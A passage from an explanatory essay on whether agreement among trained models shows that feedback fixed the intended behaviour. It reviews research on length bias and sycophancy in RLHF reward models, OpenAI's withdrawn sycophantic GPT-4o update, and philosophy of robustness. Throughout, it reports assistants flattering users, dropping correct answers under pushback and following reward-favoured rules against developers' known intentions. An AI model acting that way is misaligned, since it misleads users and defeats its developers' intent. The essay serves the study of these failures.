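where b/T is the fraction of training that the runs share. Sharing half of it loses about 63 per cent of the disagreement between fully separate runs. Sharing only a tenth loses about 31 per cent, for a saving of at most a tenth of the cost.

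The experiment that needs the least compute keeps one pretrained model and changes only the fine-tuning feedback. This tests whether feedback can change that model's behaviour, but it doesn't test other learners or other pretraining seeds. Many developers fine-tune with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used LoRA on a model that had completed about five-eighths of its training, its copies disagreed a quarter to a half as much as copies in which all the weights continued to train. The formula implies that the copies with all weights training already disagreed about 70 per cent less than separate runs, so the LoRA copies disagreed only roughly 8 to 15 per cent as much as separate runs.

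Fine-tuning runs can still vary too much to reveal a small effect. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune a 35-billion-weight model to reason in Greek, and accuracy varied more between seeds than between any of the training methods compared. Detecting the largest difference between methods, 6.3 percentage points, would have taken about 11 seeds per method, and detecting a difference of 3.2 points would have taken about 40. But the model reasoned entirely in Greek on all three seeds. A developer looking for a change as large as the invented one from 5 to 95 per cent could use far fewer fine-tuning seeds, but the results would still apply to only one pretrained model.

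## If the feedback did fix the behaviour, was it the intended behaviour?

Training different learners on the same feedback cannot show whether the feedback was right. If the feedback favours the wrong rule, every learner that fits it well should follow that rule. The agents that ran past the coin had a different problem, because their reward was correct.

### How a small preference becomes a rule

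Suppose raters compare pairs of equally good answers, one 50 words longer than the other. The developer does not want length to matter, but the raters choose the longer answer 60 per cent of the time, perhaps because it looks more thorough. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model that fits these judgements must score the longer answer higher by d, where σ(d) = 0.6, so d = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

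If the same raters choose a correct answer over an equally long wrong one 80 per cent of the time, correctness adds ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, to the reward. If reward rises steadily with length, 200 extra words add about 1.62, so a wrong answer 200 words longer than a correct one outscores it.

More judgements from the same raters would not remove the preference for length. With 100 pairs, chance could put the observed share in which raters chose the longer answer between about 50 and 70 per cent, so some reward models might learn almost no preference for length. With 10,000 pairs, the share will usually be within a percentage point of 60 per cent, and separately trained reward models will agree more closely on the unwanted preference. The preference would also change with the feedback, since raters who favoured short answers would produce reward models that favoured them too.

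Training a language model on this reward can then exaggerate the raters' preference. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It favours high-scoring answers but penalises the model for moving away from its starting behaviour. The best possible result is

π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) e^(βr(x, y)),

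where π_base(y | x) is the starting model's probability of giving answer y to prompt x, r is the reward, and β is how strongly training pursues reward. If the starting model writes the long and the short answer equally often, the odds of the long one after training are 1.5^β to one. With β = 1, the model writes the long answer 60 per cent of the time, as often as the raters chose it. With β = 5 it does so 88 per cent of the time, and with β = 10, 98 per cent.

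### Length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, looked for this effect in three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to questions, Stack uses votes on answers to technical questions, and RLCD contains preferences that a language model generated. They trained a reward model on each set, then used it to train a Llama model with 7 billion weights.

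| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the preferred answer is longer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after reinforcement learning (tokens) | 100 and 230 | 203 and 257 | 59 and 94 |
| Share of the gain in reward not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

They estimated the last row by comparing rewards only among outputs of similar length. On WebGPT, almost all of the improvement in reward came from longer outputs.

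They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only length, up to a target. On WebGPT, the resulting model beat the original 56 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for ordinary training. AI judges made these comparisons and may have favoured long answers. But choosing the longest of eight outputs from the original model produced even longer answers and won only 48 per cent of the time, so the judges cannot have been judging on length alone.

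A longer answer may be better, so the 55.7 per cent figure does not prove that the raters made mistakes. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of individual features by having a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They made 100 pairs for each of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. Three people judged each pair. Reward models and AI evaluators disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 per cent of comparisons.

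The researchers also examined 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers used jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4 per cent of the time. But on the rewritten pairs, the reward models' choices about jargon conflicted with the majority more than half the time. The reward models had apparently turned a slight imbalance in the labels into a preference that people did not share. Annotators had a clearer preference for lists, choosing them 65.5 per cent of the time, and the reward models conflicted with the majority on only about 15 per cent of those pairs. If a developer dislikes the lists a model produces, the annotators' taste is a likely cause.

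Not every reward model favours length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports how often five reward models preferred a correct solution to a mathematics problem over an incorrect one. A model based on DeBERTa did so 83.7 per cent of the time when the correct solution was verbose and 49.5 per cent when it was concise. The other four did better when the correct solution was concise. One based on Llama preferred it 81.2 per cent of the time when it was concise and 56.2 per cent when it was verbose.

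To test how much of the length bias came from the feedback, Singhal and colleagues removed examples until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On Stack, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09, and the trained model's average output fell from 257 to 148 tokens, so the imbalance in the votes had caused much of the bias. On RLCD, the correlation stayed at 0.62 after balancing, so something else in the data or the learner must have sustained it. The reward models were most confident on a small group of examples where the longer answer usually won, which suggests that length was easier to learn than other signs of quality.

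### Sycophancy

Sycophancy means seeking a user's approval in unwanted ways, for example by endorsing a false belief. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised a text more if the user claimed to like it, and often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. When the user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent. When the user questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions.

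Sharma and colleagues thought this consistency might reflect how the assistants were trained. All five had learned from human feedback, but they also shared other influences, such as web text, so the researchers examined the feedback directly. They used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset for 23 features, then fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from those features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. The effect was modest, since no feature changed the probability that a rater would prefer a response by more than about 6 percentage points. The raters also favoured truthful responses.

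In another test, users stated one of 266 misconceptions. The preference model (another name for a reward model) behind Claude 2 scored a sycophantic response above a brief correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually gave a higher score to a correction that explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic response still won 45 per cent of the time. The sycophantic responses were unusually persuasive because the researchers had picked the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts for each. The percentages therefore show what strong optimisation could exploit, and ordinary sycophantic responses might win less often.

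Agreement is not a fault when the user is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore checked whether users' claims were valid before judging the responses. In the Anthropic dataset, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5 per cent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own prompts, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, whose annotators come from five countries. In many cases, the preference for agreement was strongest where agreement was appropriate.

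The datasets differed most on invalid claims about morals and relationships. Raters favoured agreement by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, but slightly disfavoured it in Community Alignment (−2.3). Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate answers to their own prompts will favour agreement more, because they may share the mistake in the prompt. The Chatbot Arena result fits this, but the datasets also differ in their prompts and responses, which could also explain the gap.

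Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 models from five developers on prompts designed to elicit sycophancy. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 per cent. Adding a short profile that matched the user raised the rate in every model, by 0.3 to 21.4 percentage points. Although the direction of this effect was consistent, the wide range of rates without a profile shows that assistants need not be sycophantic to any particular degree.

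### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, released on 25 April 2025, that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI trained the update with a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because the changes were made together, OpenAI's account does not establish how much the ratings contributed.

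OpenAI's tests before release had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But their approval was poor evidence that the new reward was right, because the reward was also based on approval. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its published principles for model behaviour discouraged it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company decided to trust the users' response instead.

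### How much comes from pretraining?

Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 before its reinforcement learning began, so the preference model cannot have been the only cause. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each training stage of three open models. The tests covered giving up a correct answer when a user objects, agreeing with a user's opinion, and flattering users who ask for advice. Each cell gives the percentage of sycophantic responses after pretraining, after fine-tuning on demonstrations, and after training on preferences.

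| Test | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer | 66, 53, 48 | 78, 61, 64 | 59, 51, 45 |
| Agreeing with an opinion | 71, 92, 92 | 72, 80, 82 | 72, 85, 92 |
| Flattering advice | 41, 77, 74 | 53, 84, 88 | 48, 75, 74 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that it is probably not the main cause of sycophancy. This does not rule out feedback in general, because demonstrations are feedback too. Other AI models wrote many of these demonstrations after their own preference training, so the new models could have learned raters' tastes indirectly.

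Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that sycophancy includes two behaviours with different origins. They tested 13 model versions from five lineages. The first behaviour, giving weight to a claim in the prompt, was already present in all the pretrained models, which gave more weight to a claim from a professor than to one from an unreliable stranger. The second, giving up an answer during a conversation, mostly appeared after further training. When the user replied only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models usually kept their correct answers, but every model with further training gave them up more often than the pretrained model it came from.

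The two studies' findings seem to conflict on Tülu 3, a model built from a pretrained Llama 3.1 model. Yang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on demonstrations made the model less likely to give up a correct answer, while Yao and colleagues found that it made the model more likely to do so. The wording of the objections may explain much of the difference. Yang and colleagues' simulated users offered arguments and citations, whereas Yao and colleagues' bare objection gave no reason. When Yao and colleagues' user named a different answer, the pretrained Llama 3.1 switched to it on about half of the questions.

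Feedback and pretraining also interact, so it may not be possible to attribute a separate share of sycophancy to each. In Shapira and colleagues' formula, training multiplies the starting model's odds of giving a response. Suppose the reward multiplies the odds of agreement by 7.6, as in the length example with β = 5. A model that initially agrees with a false claim half the time will then agree 88 per cent of the time, but one that initially agrees 1 per cent of the time will then agree only about 7 per cent of the time.

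Reward models can also favour agreeing with a user's mistake over correcting it. Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of many prompts containing a user's mistake. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. Selecting the highest-scoring of several responses increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

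### Checking the feedback against the intention

A developer can audit the feedback without training another model. For the brief-or-correct assistant, the developer could ask people with more time and access to reference works to judge a sample of the pairs the raters judged, without seeing the original labels. If they choose "28, or 29 in a leap year" where the hurried raters chose "28", the error is in the feedback. Auditing only a reward model could be misleading, because some of its preferences may not come from the raters. Christian and colleagues traced the differences between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models to the word probabilities of the underlying pretrained models.

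The audit can also be wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used an AI grader, which matched the majority of human judgements on 92 per cent of 299 test examples. Mistakes at that rate are unlikely to explain a 23-point gap, but they could create or hide a 1.5-point gap if they mostly favour one side.

Researchers can test whether a suspected fault in the feedback affects behaviour by changing the raters or their instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with an AI judge that followed written grading rules. For each of 20 values they thought likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness, they compared rules that emphasised the value with rules that suppressed it. The rules emphasising "social harmony", for example, rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was higher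 for all 20 values when the rules emphasised them, averaging 39.9 per cent against 36.9. When the researchers chose 20 values at random, emphasising them increased inappropriate agreement for some and reduced it for others.

Replacing human raters with an AI model may introduce a different bias. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that most of the five AI judges it tested favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones. All five usually chose the longer answer when it was more complete.

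Sharma and colleagues estimated how much a better judge could reduce sycophancy. They sampled 4,096 responses to each of the hardest misconceptions from a model instructed to be sycophantic, then had a judge select the best one. With Claude 2's preference model as the judge, about 75 per cent of the selected responses were sycophantic. With an ideal judge that always preferred the truth, about 25 per cent still were, presumably because none of the 4,096 responses to those misconceptions corrected the user.

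The developer also needs test prompts on which the literal feedback and the stated intention conflict. If the raters tended to reward agreement and the company's principles call for accuracy, a suitable prompt is one in which a user insists that February always has 28 days. A model that agrees may have learned to do so from the feedback or from pretraining, and retraining it on corrected judgements helps to tell which. Bharadwaj and colleagues added examples in which the answer with the exaggerated feature was marked as worse, and the reward models' conflicts with the human majority fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent. Most of the conflict remained, so either the correction was too weak or the labels were only part of the cause.

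A correction can also remove something the developer wanted. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments in which two methods of reducing length bias more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

### When the intention is unclear

All these checks assume that the developer can say what the intended behaviour is. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the withdrawn update, OpenAI said that it had designed ChatGPT to be useful, supportive and respectful of different values, and that one default personality could not suit all of its 500 million weekly users. Being supportive can conflict with being accurate, and listing both as goals does not settle which should come first.

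Yang and colleagues used one test that counts emotional validation as sycophancy. A developer who wants an assistant to comfort distressed users might consider the same response a success. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge nuance in how far an assistant should defer to a user who challenges it.

Even for the February question, the right answer depends on what the developer wanted. "28" might be the intended answer in an app that teaches young children the months, and a mistake in one that schedules payments. If two managers disagree about which app they are building, they cannot settle it by retraining the assistant with other seeds, learners or raters. They can look at how the assistant behaves under each version of the feedback, but they still have to decide which version they want.

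## When is agreement good evidence after all?

Ten assistants that all choose "28" for February do tell the developer something. Their agreement all but rules out an even choice between the two answers, and it also supports a prediction about the next run. Suppose the developer starts with no idea what share of runs will choose "28", and treats every share from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. After n runs that all choose "28", the probability that the next one will do the same is

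(n + 1) / (n + 2),

which is 11/12, or about 92 per cent, for ten runs.

If several models trained the same way agree, the next one will probably agree too. This prediction is equally reliable whether the reward or the learner produced the agreement. A company that retrains its assistant every month from the same data and pretrained model can therefore rely on the prediction without knowing the cause. The cause matters when the company switches to another pretrained model or wants to know whether the shared answer is right.

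### Levins's independent lies

Philosophers of science call a result robust if scientists obtain it by several different methods. Much of their debate about robustness goes back to the biologist Richard Levins, who in 1966 considered what to do when every available model of a population contains false simplifications. Levins proposed comparing models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways, and wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". If the models all lead to the same result, it probably does not depend on any one simplification.

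Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement does not make a result true. Levins's *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (1993) restates their argument as three cases. If scientists know that one of the models is true, and every model implies the result, the result is true. If they know that every model is false, the agreement proves nothing. If they don't know whether any model is true, the result remains unproven.

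Levins replied that models are usually partly true, and that the purpose of comparing them is to find out what the shared part implies. Let C be the part that all the models share, let V₁, V₂ and so on be the parts that vary, and let R be the result. If C with V₁ implies R, C with V₂ implies R, and so on, then

C and (V₁ or V₂ or …) ⇒ R.

If the varied parts cover every admissible alternative, C alone implies R. To conclude that R is true, scientists still need separate evidence that C is true.

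For ten assistants trained with different seeds, C includes both the learner and the reward. Their agreement supports the claim that this reward and this learner together lead to "28". To show that the reward alone does so, the developer has to train other learners with the same reward, which moves the learner from C into the varied part. Levins also demands separate evidence about C, so the developer still needs to check that the reward expresses the intention.

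### When climate models agree

Climate scientists often run many models and report the findings on which the models agree. Parker (2011), in *When Climate Models Agree*, examined several arguments for trusting such findings and called the results disappointing. None of the arguments showed that when the climate models of the time agreed on an interesting hypothesis about the future, it was likely to be true, or that scientists should be significantly more confident in it. Parker still regarded the expectation of a warmer world as well founded on other grounds. Dethier describes scepticism about agreement as the apparent consensus among philosophers, but thinks the problem lies in relying on agreement rather than in the models, which may be more informative when scientists use them in other ways.

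Gluck (2023), in *Robustness of Climate Models*, uses election forecasts to illustrate the difficulty. Three models that differ only slightly in how much weight they give to recent economic growth will naturally predict the same winner, so their agreement should add little confidence. Agreement is stronger evidence when one model is based on the economy, another on the candidates' popularity and a third on their policies. Gluck argues that climate models resemble the first group, because overlapping groups of scientists developed them and they share a lot of code.

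Parker also wrote that, in a better collection of models, scientists should be able to expect at least one to be adequate for judging the hypothesis. If they cannot run the whole collection, they should choose the models whose results are likely to differ most. A developer who follows this advice would pick learners because they seem likely to disagree about February, not because they are easy to obtain.

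### Excluding a rival explanation

It is hard to say how different two methods must be for their agreement to be good evidence. Many philosophers have required them to be independent in some sense, for instance in their chances of error. Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, argues that good scientific evidence often fails this test. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains moving in water. He then saw the same motion in pollen from other plants and in powdered minerals. These experiments were alike in most respects and could have shared many errors, but each could have excluded an explanation that the earlier ones had left open. If the motion had come from a vital force in living matter, the minerals should have stayed still.

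On Schupbach's account, a new method adds support for a hypothesis H if it can discriminate between H and a rival H′ that the earlier evidence E did not exclude. H must make the new result Rₙ very likely, and H′ must make it very unlikely:

p(Rₙ | H, E) ≈ 1 and p(Rₙ | H′, E) ≈ 0.

If the hypotheses exclude one another, and C now stands for all other explanations, obtaining the result gives

p(H | E, Rₙ) ≈ p(H | E) / [p(H | E) + p(C | E) × p(Rₙ | C, E)].

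The more plausible a rival explanation was, the more support the remaining explanations gain when it is excluded. Suppose that, after ten fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model, the developer gives a probability of 0.4 to the reward having fixed the answer, 0.4 to an accident of that pretraining run, and 0.2 to a bias that every such pretraining run produces. Several new pretraining runs then also lead to "28". The same accident is very unlikely to recur every time, so the probability that the reward fixed the answer rises to 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. The probability of the common bias rises by the same factor, to 0.33, because it would make the new result just as likely. If the developer had started with 0.76 for the reward and only 0.04 for the accident, excluding the accident would have raised the probability for the reward only to 0.79.

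The next table applies the condition to the changes a developer might make.

| What differs in the new runs | Rival that agreement could exclude | Rivals that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning seed | An accident of the data order or of the newly added weights | Anything inherited from the pretrained model |
| Pretraining seed | An accident of one pretraining run | The pretraining text, the architecture |
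| Pretraining text | A habit learned from that text | The architecture, the optimiser, the input encoding |
| Architecture | A preference peculiar to one design | The optimiser, the input encoding, biases common to the designs |

None of these changes can exclude the possibility that the feedback taught the wrong rule.

A change that looks large can still fail Schupbach's condition. The nine sequential networks that McCoy, Frank and Linzen trained on English verbs differed in many details, but we would expect them to agree equally strongly whether the cause was the training sentences or a shared preference for the nearest noun. Agreement from the tree-structured networks could have ruled out that preference as the explanation, but those networks followed the grammatical rule instead.

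Schupbach's example also shows why the developer should change the feedback as well as the learner. The motion Brown saw persisted through changes of particle, liquid, container and lighting, but it varied with temperature and the size of the particles. Both facts helped the physicist Jean Perrin attribute the motion to movements within the liquid. Similarly, a behaviour that the feedback fixed should persist across different learners but change when the feedback changes.

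### Witnesses who were bound to agree

Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts Schupbach's account for experiments like Brown's but argues that it fails for many comparisons of scientific models. Molecular motion would directly explain why a grain moves. But the fact that a treatment works cannot by itself explain why a computer model predicts that it will, because the model must also reflect the relevant facts.

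If a developer wants to know whether the reward fixed the answer, each training run is an experiment on the reward, and Schupbach's account applies directly. The runs are more like scientific models if the developer wants to know whether the shared answer is right, and the developer then needs some reason to think that their answers depend on what is right.

Harris illustrates the difference with murder investigations. In one, either everyone in a room saw the murder or nobody did, and they have all committed to naming the same suspect either way. After hearing one person, the investigator learns nothing from the rest. Likewise, ten assistants from a learner that always learns "be brief" provide no more evidence than one.

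In the other investigation, exactly one person in the room saw the murder, and the investigator does not know who. If everyone independently names the same suspect, the witness must have named that suspect too. The agreement is clearly good evidence, but Schupbach's account does not cover it, because the suspect's guilt cannot explain the answers of people who saw nothing. Orzack and Sober's case of one true model and Parker's ideal collection work in the same way. If the developer knew that at least one learner in a set had learned "be correct", a unanimous answer would have to be correct. But the developer could not learn from the agreement itself that the set contained such a learner.

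### Estimating accuracy from disagreement

Experiments in machine learning make a stronger case for agreement, because they compare it with measured accuracy. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of image networks and measured how often the two networks in a pair labelled new images differently. Two networks that each mislabel 34 per cent of the images could disagree on none of them, if they make identical mistakes, or on as many as 68 per cent, if their mistakes never overlap. In practice, the rate of disagreement was close to the error rate. The table gives averages for ResNet18 networks trained on 10,000 small photographs of ten kinds of object.

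| What differed between the two networks | Error rate | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training images and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the images only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

A developer could therefore estimate accuracy on new images without labelling them. The match was slightly worse when both networks had trained on the same images, as runs with different seeds do.

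Jiang and colleagues proved that the two rates are equal on average if the runs are calibrated as a group. This means that whenever a share q of runs gives some answer, that answer is right in a share q of such cases. Consider all the two-choice questions on which a share q of runs picks the first answer. Two random runs disagree with probability

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).

Consider questions with two possible answers, where a share q of runs pick the first. Calibration means that the first answer is right on a share q of these questions. A run errs with probability 1 − q when the first answer is right and q when it is wrong, so the average error rate is 2q(1 − q). Two independent runs disagree at the same rate. If 80 per cent of runs pick the first answer, the error and disagreement rates are both 32 per cent.

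When every run gives the same answer, q is 1, and calibration requires that answer to be right every time. The theorem therefore assumes that unanimous answers are right, which is what a developer with ten matching answers wants to find out.

Suppose a test has 900 ordinary questions, on which the assistants are calibrated and the disagreement and error rates are both 10 per cent, and 100 questions like the one about February, on which every assistant gives the brief, wrong answer. Over the whole test, the disagreement rate is 9 per cent but the error rate is 19 per cent. McCoy, Min and Linzen's 100 copies of BERT nearly always gave the same wrong answer on passive sentences. Each got at least 96 per cent of the examples wrong, so any two disagreed on at most 8 per cent.

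Even when the disagreement rate matches the error rate over a whole test set, the two can differ on individual questions. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work in which disagreement was higher than error on many examples and lower on many others, and the differences cancelled out. A developer who cares about one kind of probe cannot count on the differences cancelling out for that kind.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar data

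Calibration can also fail when the data change. Jiang and colleagues trained each network on one style of image (photographs, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested the networks across these styles, using the same seven kinds of object throughout. For pretrained networks, disagreement roughly equalled error in most combinations of training and test style. The exceptions were networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and those trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

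Kirsch and Gal (2022) re-examined the method in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* and found that calibration can deteriorate as disagreement rises. When this happens, the estimate is least reliable when the developer most needs it. Checking calibration on a new dataset also requires labels, which the method was meant to avoid. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but think developers can probably assume calibration on familiar data.

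When researchers plot many networks' accuracy on new data against their accuracy on familiar data, the points often lie near a straight line. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek and colleagues (2022) found that when this happens, the agreement between pairs of networks also follows a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept. Measuring agreement requires no labels on the new data, so a developer can find the line from agreement and use it to predict accuracy. If the line has a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.1, a network that is 90 per cent accurate on familiar data should be about 62 per cent accurate on the new data.

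The pattern held across many networks and datasets, but Baek and colleagues do not claim it is universal. It would fail if all the networks made the same mistake. If every network answers "28" to every question about February, agreement on those questions is 100 per cent however accurate the networks are elsewhere. The line is then flat and predicts perfect accuracy, but their actual accuracy on those questions is zero.

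### Two networks that saw different faces

A striking case of agreement comes from networks that shared no training examples. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and can then generate a new image by starting from pure noise and gradually removing it. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, divided a collection of face photographs into non-overlapping sets and trained a separate network on each.

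With up to 100 images per set, the networks memorised and reproduced their training images. With 1,000, the generated faces still resembled particular training images but were distorted. With 100,000, two networks that started from the same noise generated nearly identical faces, which no longer resembled the images in either training set. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found similar results with pictures of bedrooms and with another network design.

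This agreement shows that the networks' behaviour did not depend on the particular images they were trained on, which changing only the seed could not show. The networks' bias cannot be the whole explanation for the agreement, because the same kind of network produced different faces when the training sets were small. The large sets must have contained enough information about faces in general to make the networks agree.

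But they needed a strong inductive bias to do so. The number of examples needed to learn an arbitrary distribution grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and these images had 80 by 80 pixels. A learner with no preference among distributions would need far more than 100,000 faces.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues also distinguish convergence from correctness. Let f_S be the denoising function a network learns from training set S, f̄ the average of such functions over many possible sets, and f* the best possible function. The average squared error then has two parts:

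E‖f_S − f*‖² = ‖f̄ − f*‖² + E‖f_S − f̄‖².

For two independent training sets, the expected squared difference between the learned functions is

E‖f_S₁ − f_S₂‖² = 2E‖f_S − f̄‖².

The two networks' agreement shows that the last term of the first equation is small, but it gives no information about ‖f̄ − f*‖², the error that all such networks share.

To examine the shared error, the researchers used artificial images for which they knew the best solution, at least approximately. The networks were close to optimal on images of smooth regions with smooth boundaries. They did worse on images of a single disc that varied only in the disc's horizontal position, vertical position, size and brightness, and in the brightness of the background. An ideal denoiser for slightly noisy discs would preserve only these five kinds of variation. The networks also preserved ripples along the disc's edge and across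 the background, a tendency that suits photographs but let some noise through in these images.

In another test, the researchers rearranged the pixels of every face in the same way. This loses no information, because the rearrangement is reversible. Yet the networks performed substantially worse, because neighbouring pixels no longer belonged to neighbouring parts of the face. Good performance on ordinary faces therefore depended on a match between the faces and the networks' bias.

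### Do networks converge on real structure?

One could argue from the face experiment that networks agree for the same reason Brown's experiments did. Pollen and powdered stone moved alike because molecules are real. On this view, two networks produced the same face because both learned the real structure of faces. Their shared bias would be no cause for suspicion, since evolution and engineering both favour learners suited to the world, and agreement between good learners is therefore a sign that they are right.

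The argument has some force, because a network that had learned an arbitrary pattern would be unlikely to generate convincing new faces. Kadkhodaie and colleagues note, however, that visual quality does not guarantee that the error the networks share is small. The structure of the rearranged faces was also just as real, but it was much harder for the networks to learn. This suggests that the argument is limited, because networks converge most readily on real structure of the kinds they are biased towards.

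Shortcuts are also real regularities in the training data, which is a larger difficulty for the developer. The coin in CoinRun was at the right-hand end of every training level, and the shorter answer was correct for all of the developer's original questions. Training data can contain several genuine regularities, so a learner that finds one may not have found the one the developer meant.

### The same concepts with different goals

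Two models may learn the same concepts and still act on different goals. Training puts strong pressure on a model to learn accurate concepts. A language model that has not learned what a leap year is will make mistakes when predicting calendars, timetables and birthdays, so many different networks may learn the concept. But an assistant that follows "be brief" receives no penalty on the original questions.

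The developer can test for shared knowledge separately by asking each assistant whether February ever has 29 days, with "yes" and "no" as the candidate answers. Both might answer correctly, which would show that they share the relevant knowledge, and still give different answers to the original question about February.

Real models have shown the same separation. Some worked out the right answer to a mathematics problem and then chose option A, and one endorsed the Charter but usually picked the cheapest crew.

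Shared concepts can still help a developer, because feedback can more easily teach a rule that uses a concept the model already has. If most capable models come to understand correctness well, a few judgements about February may be enough to make them answer correctly. But pretraining also gives them concepts of length, popularity and what a hurried rater will probably approve, so the developer still has to supply those judgements.

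A capable model may learn an accurate concept of what its developers want, since people write about their intentions and a model can learn to predict them. Ten assistants could all correctly report that the developer prefers "28, or 29 in a leap year", but still all choose "28" when the reward depends on their answer.
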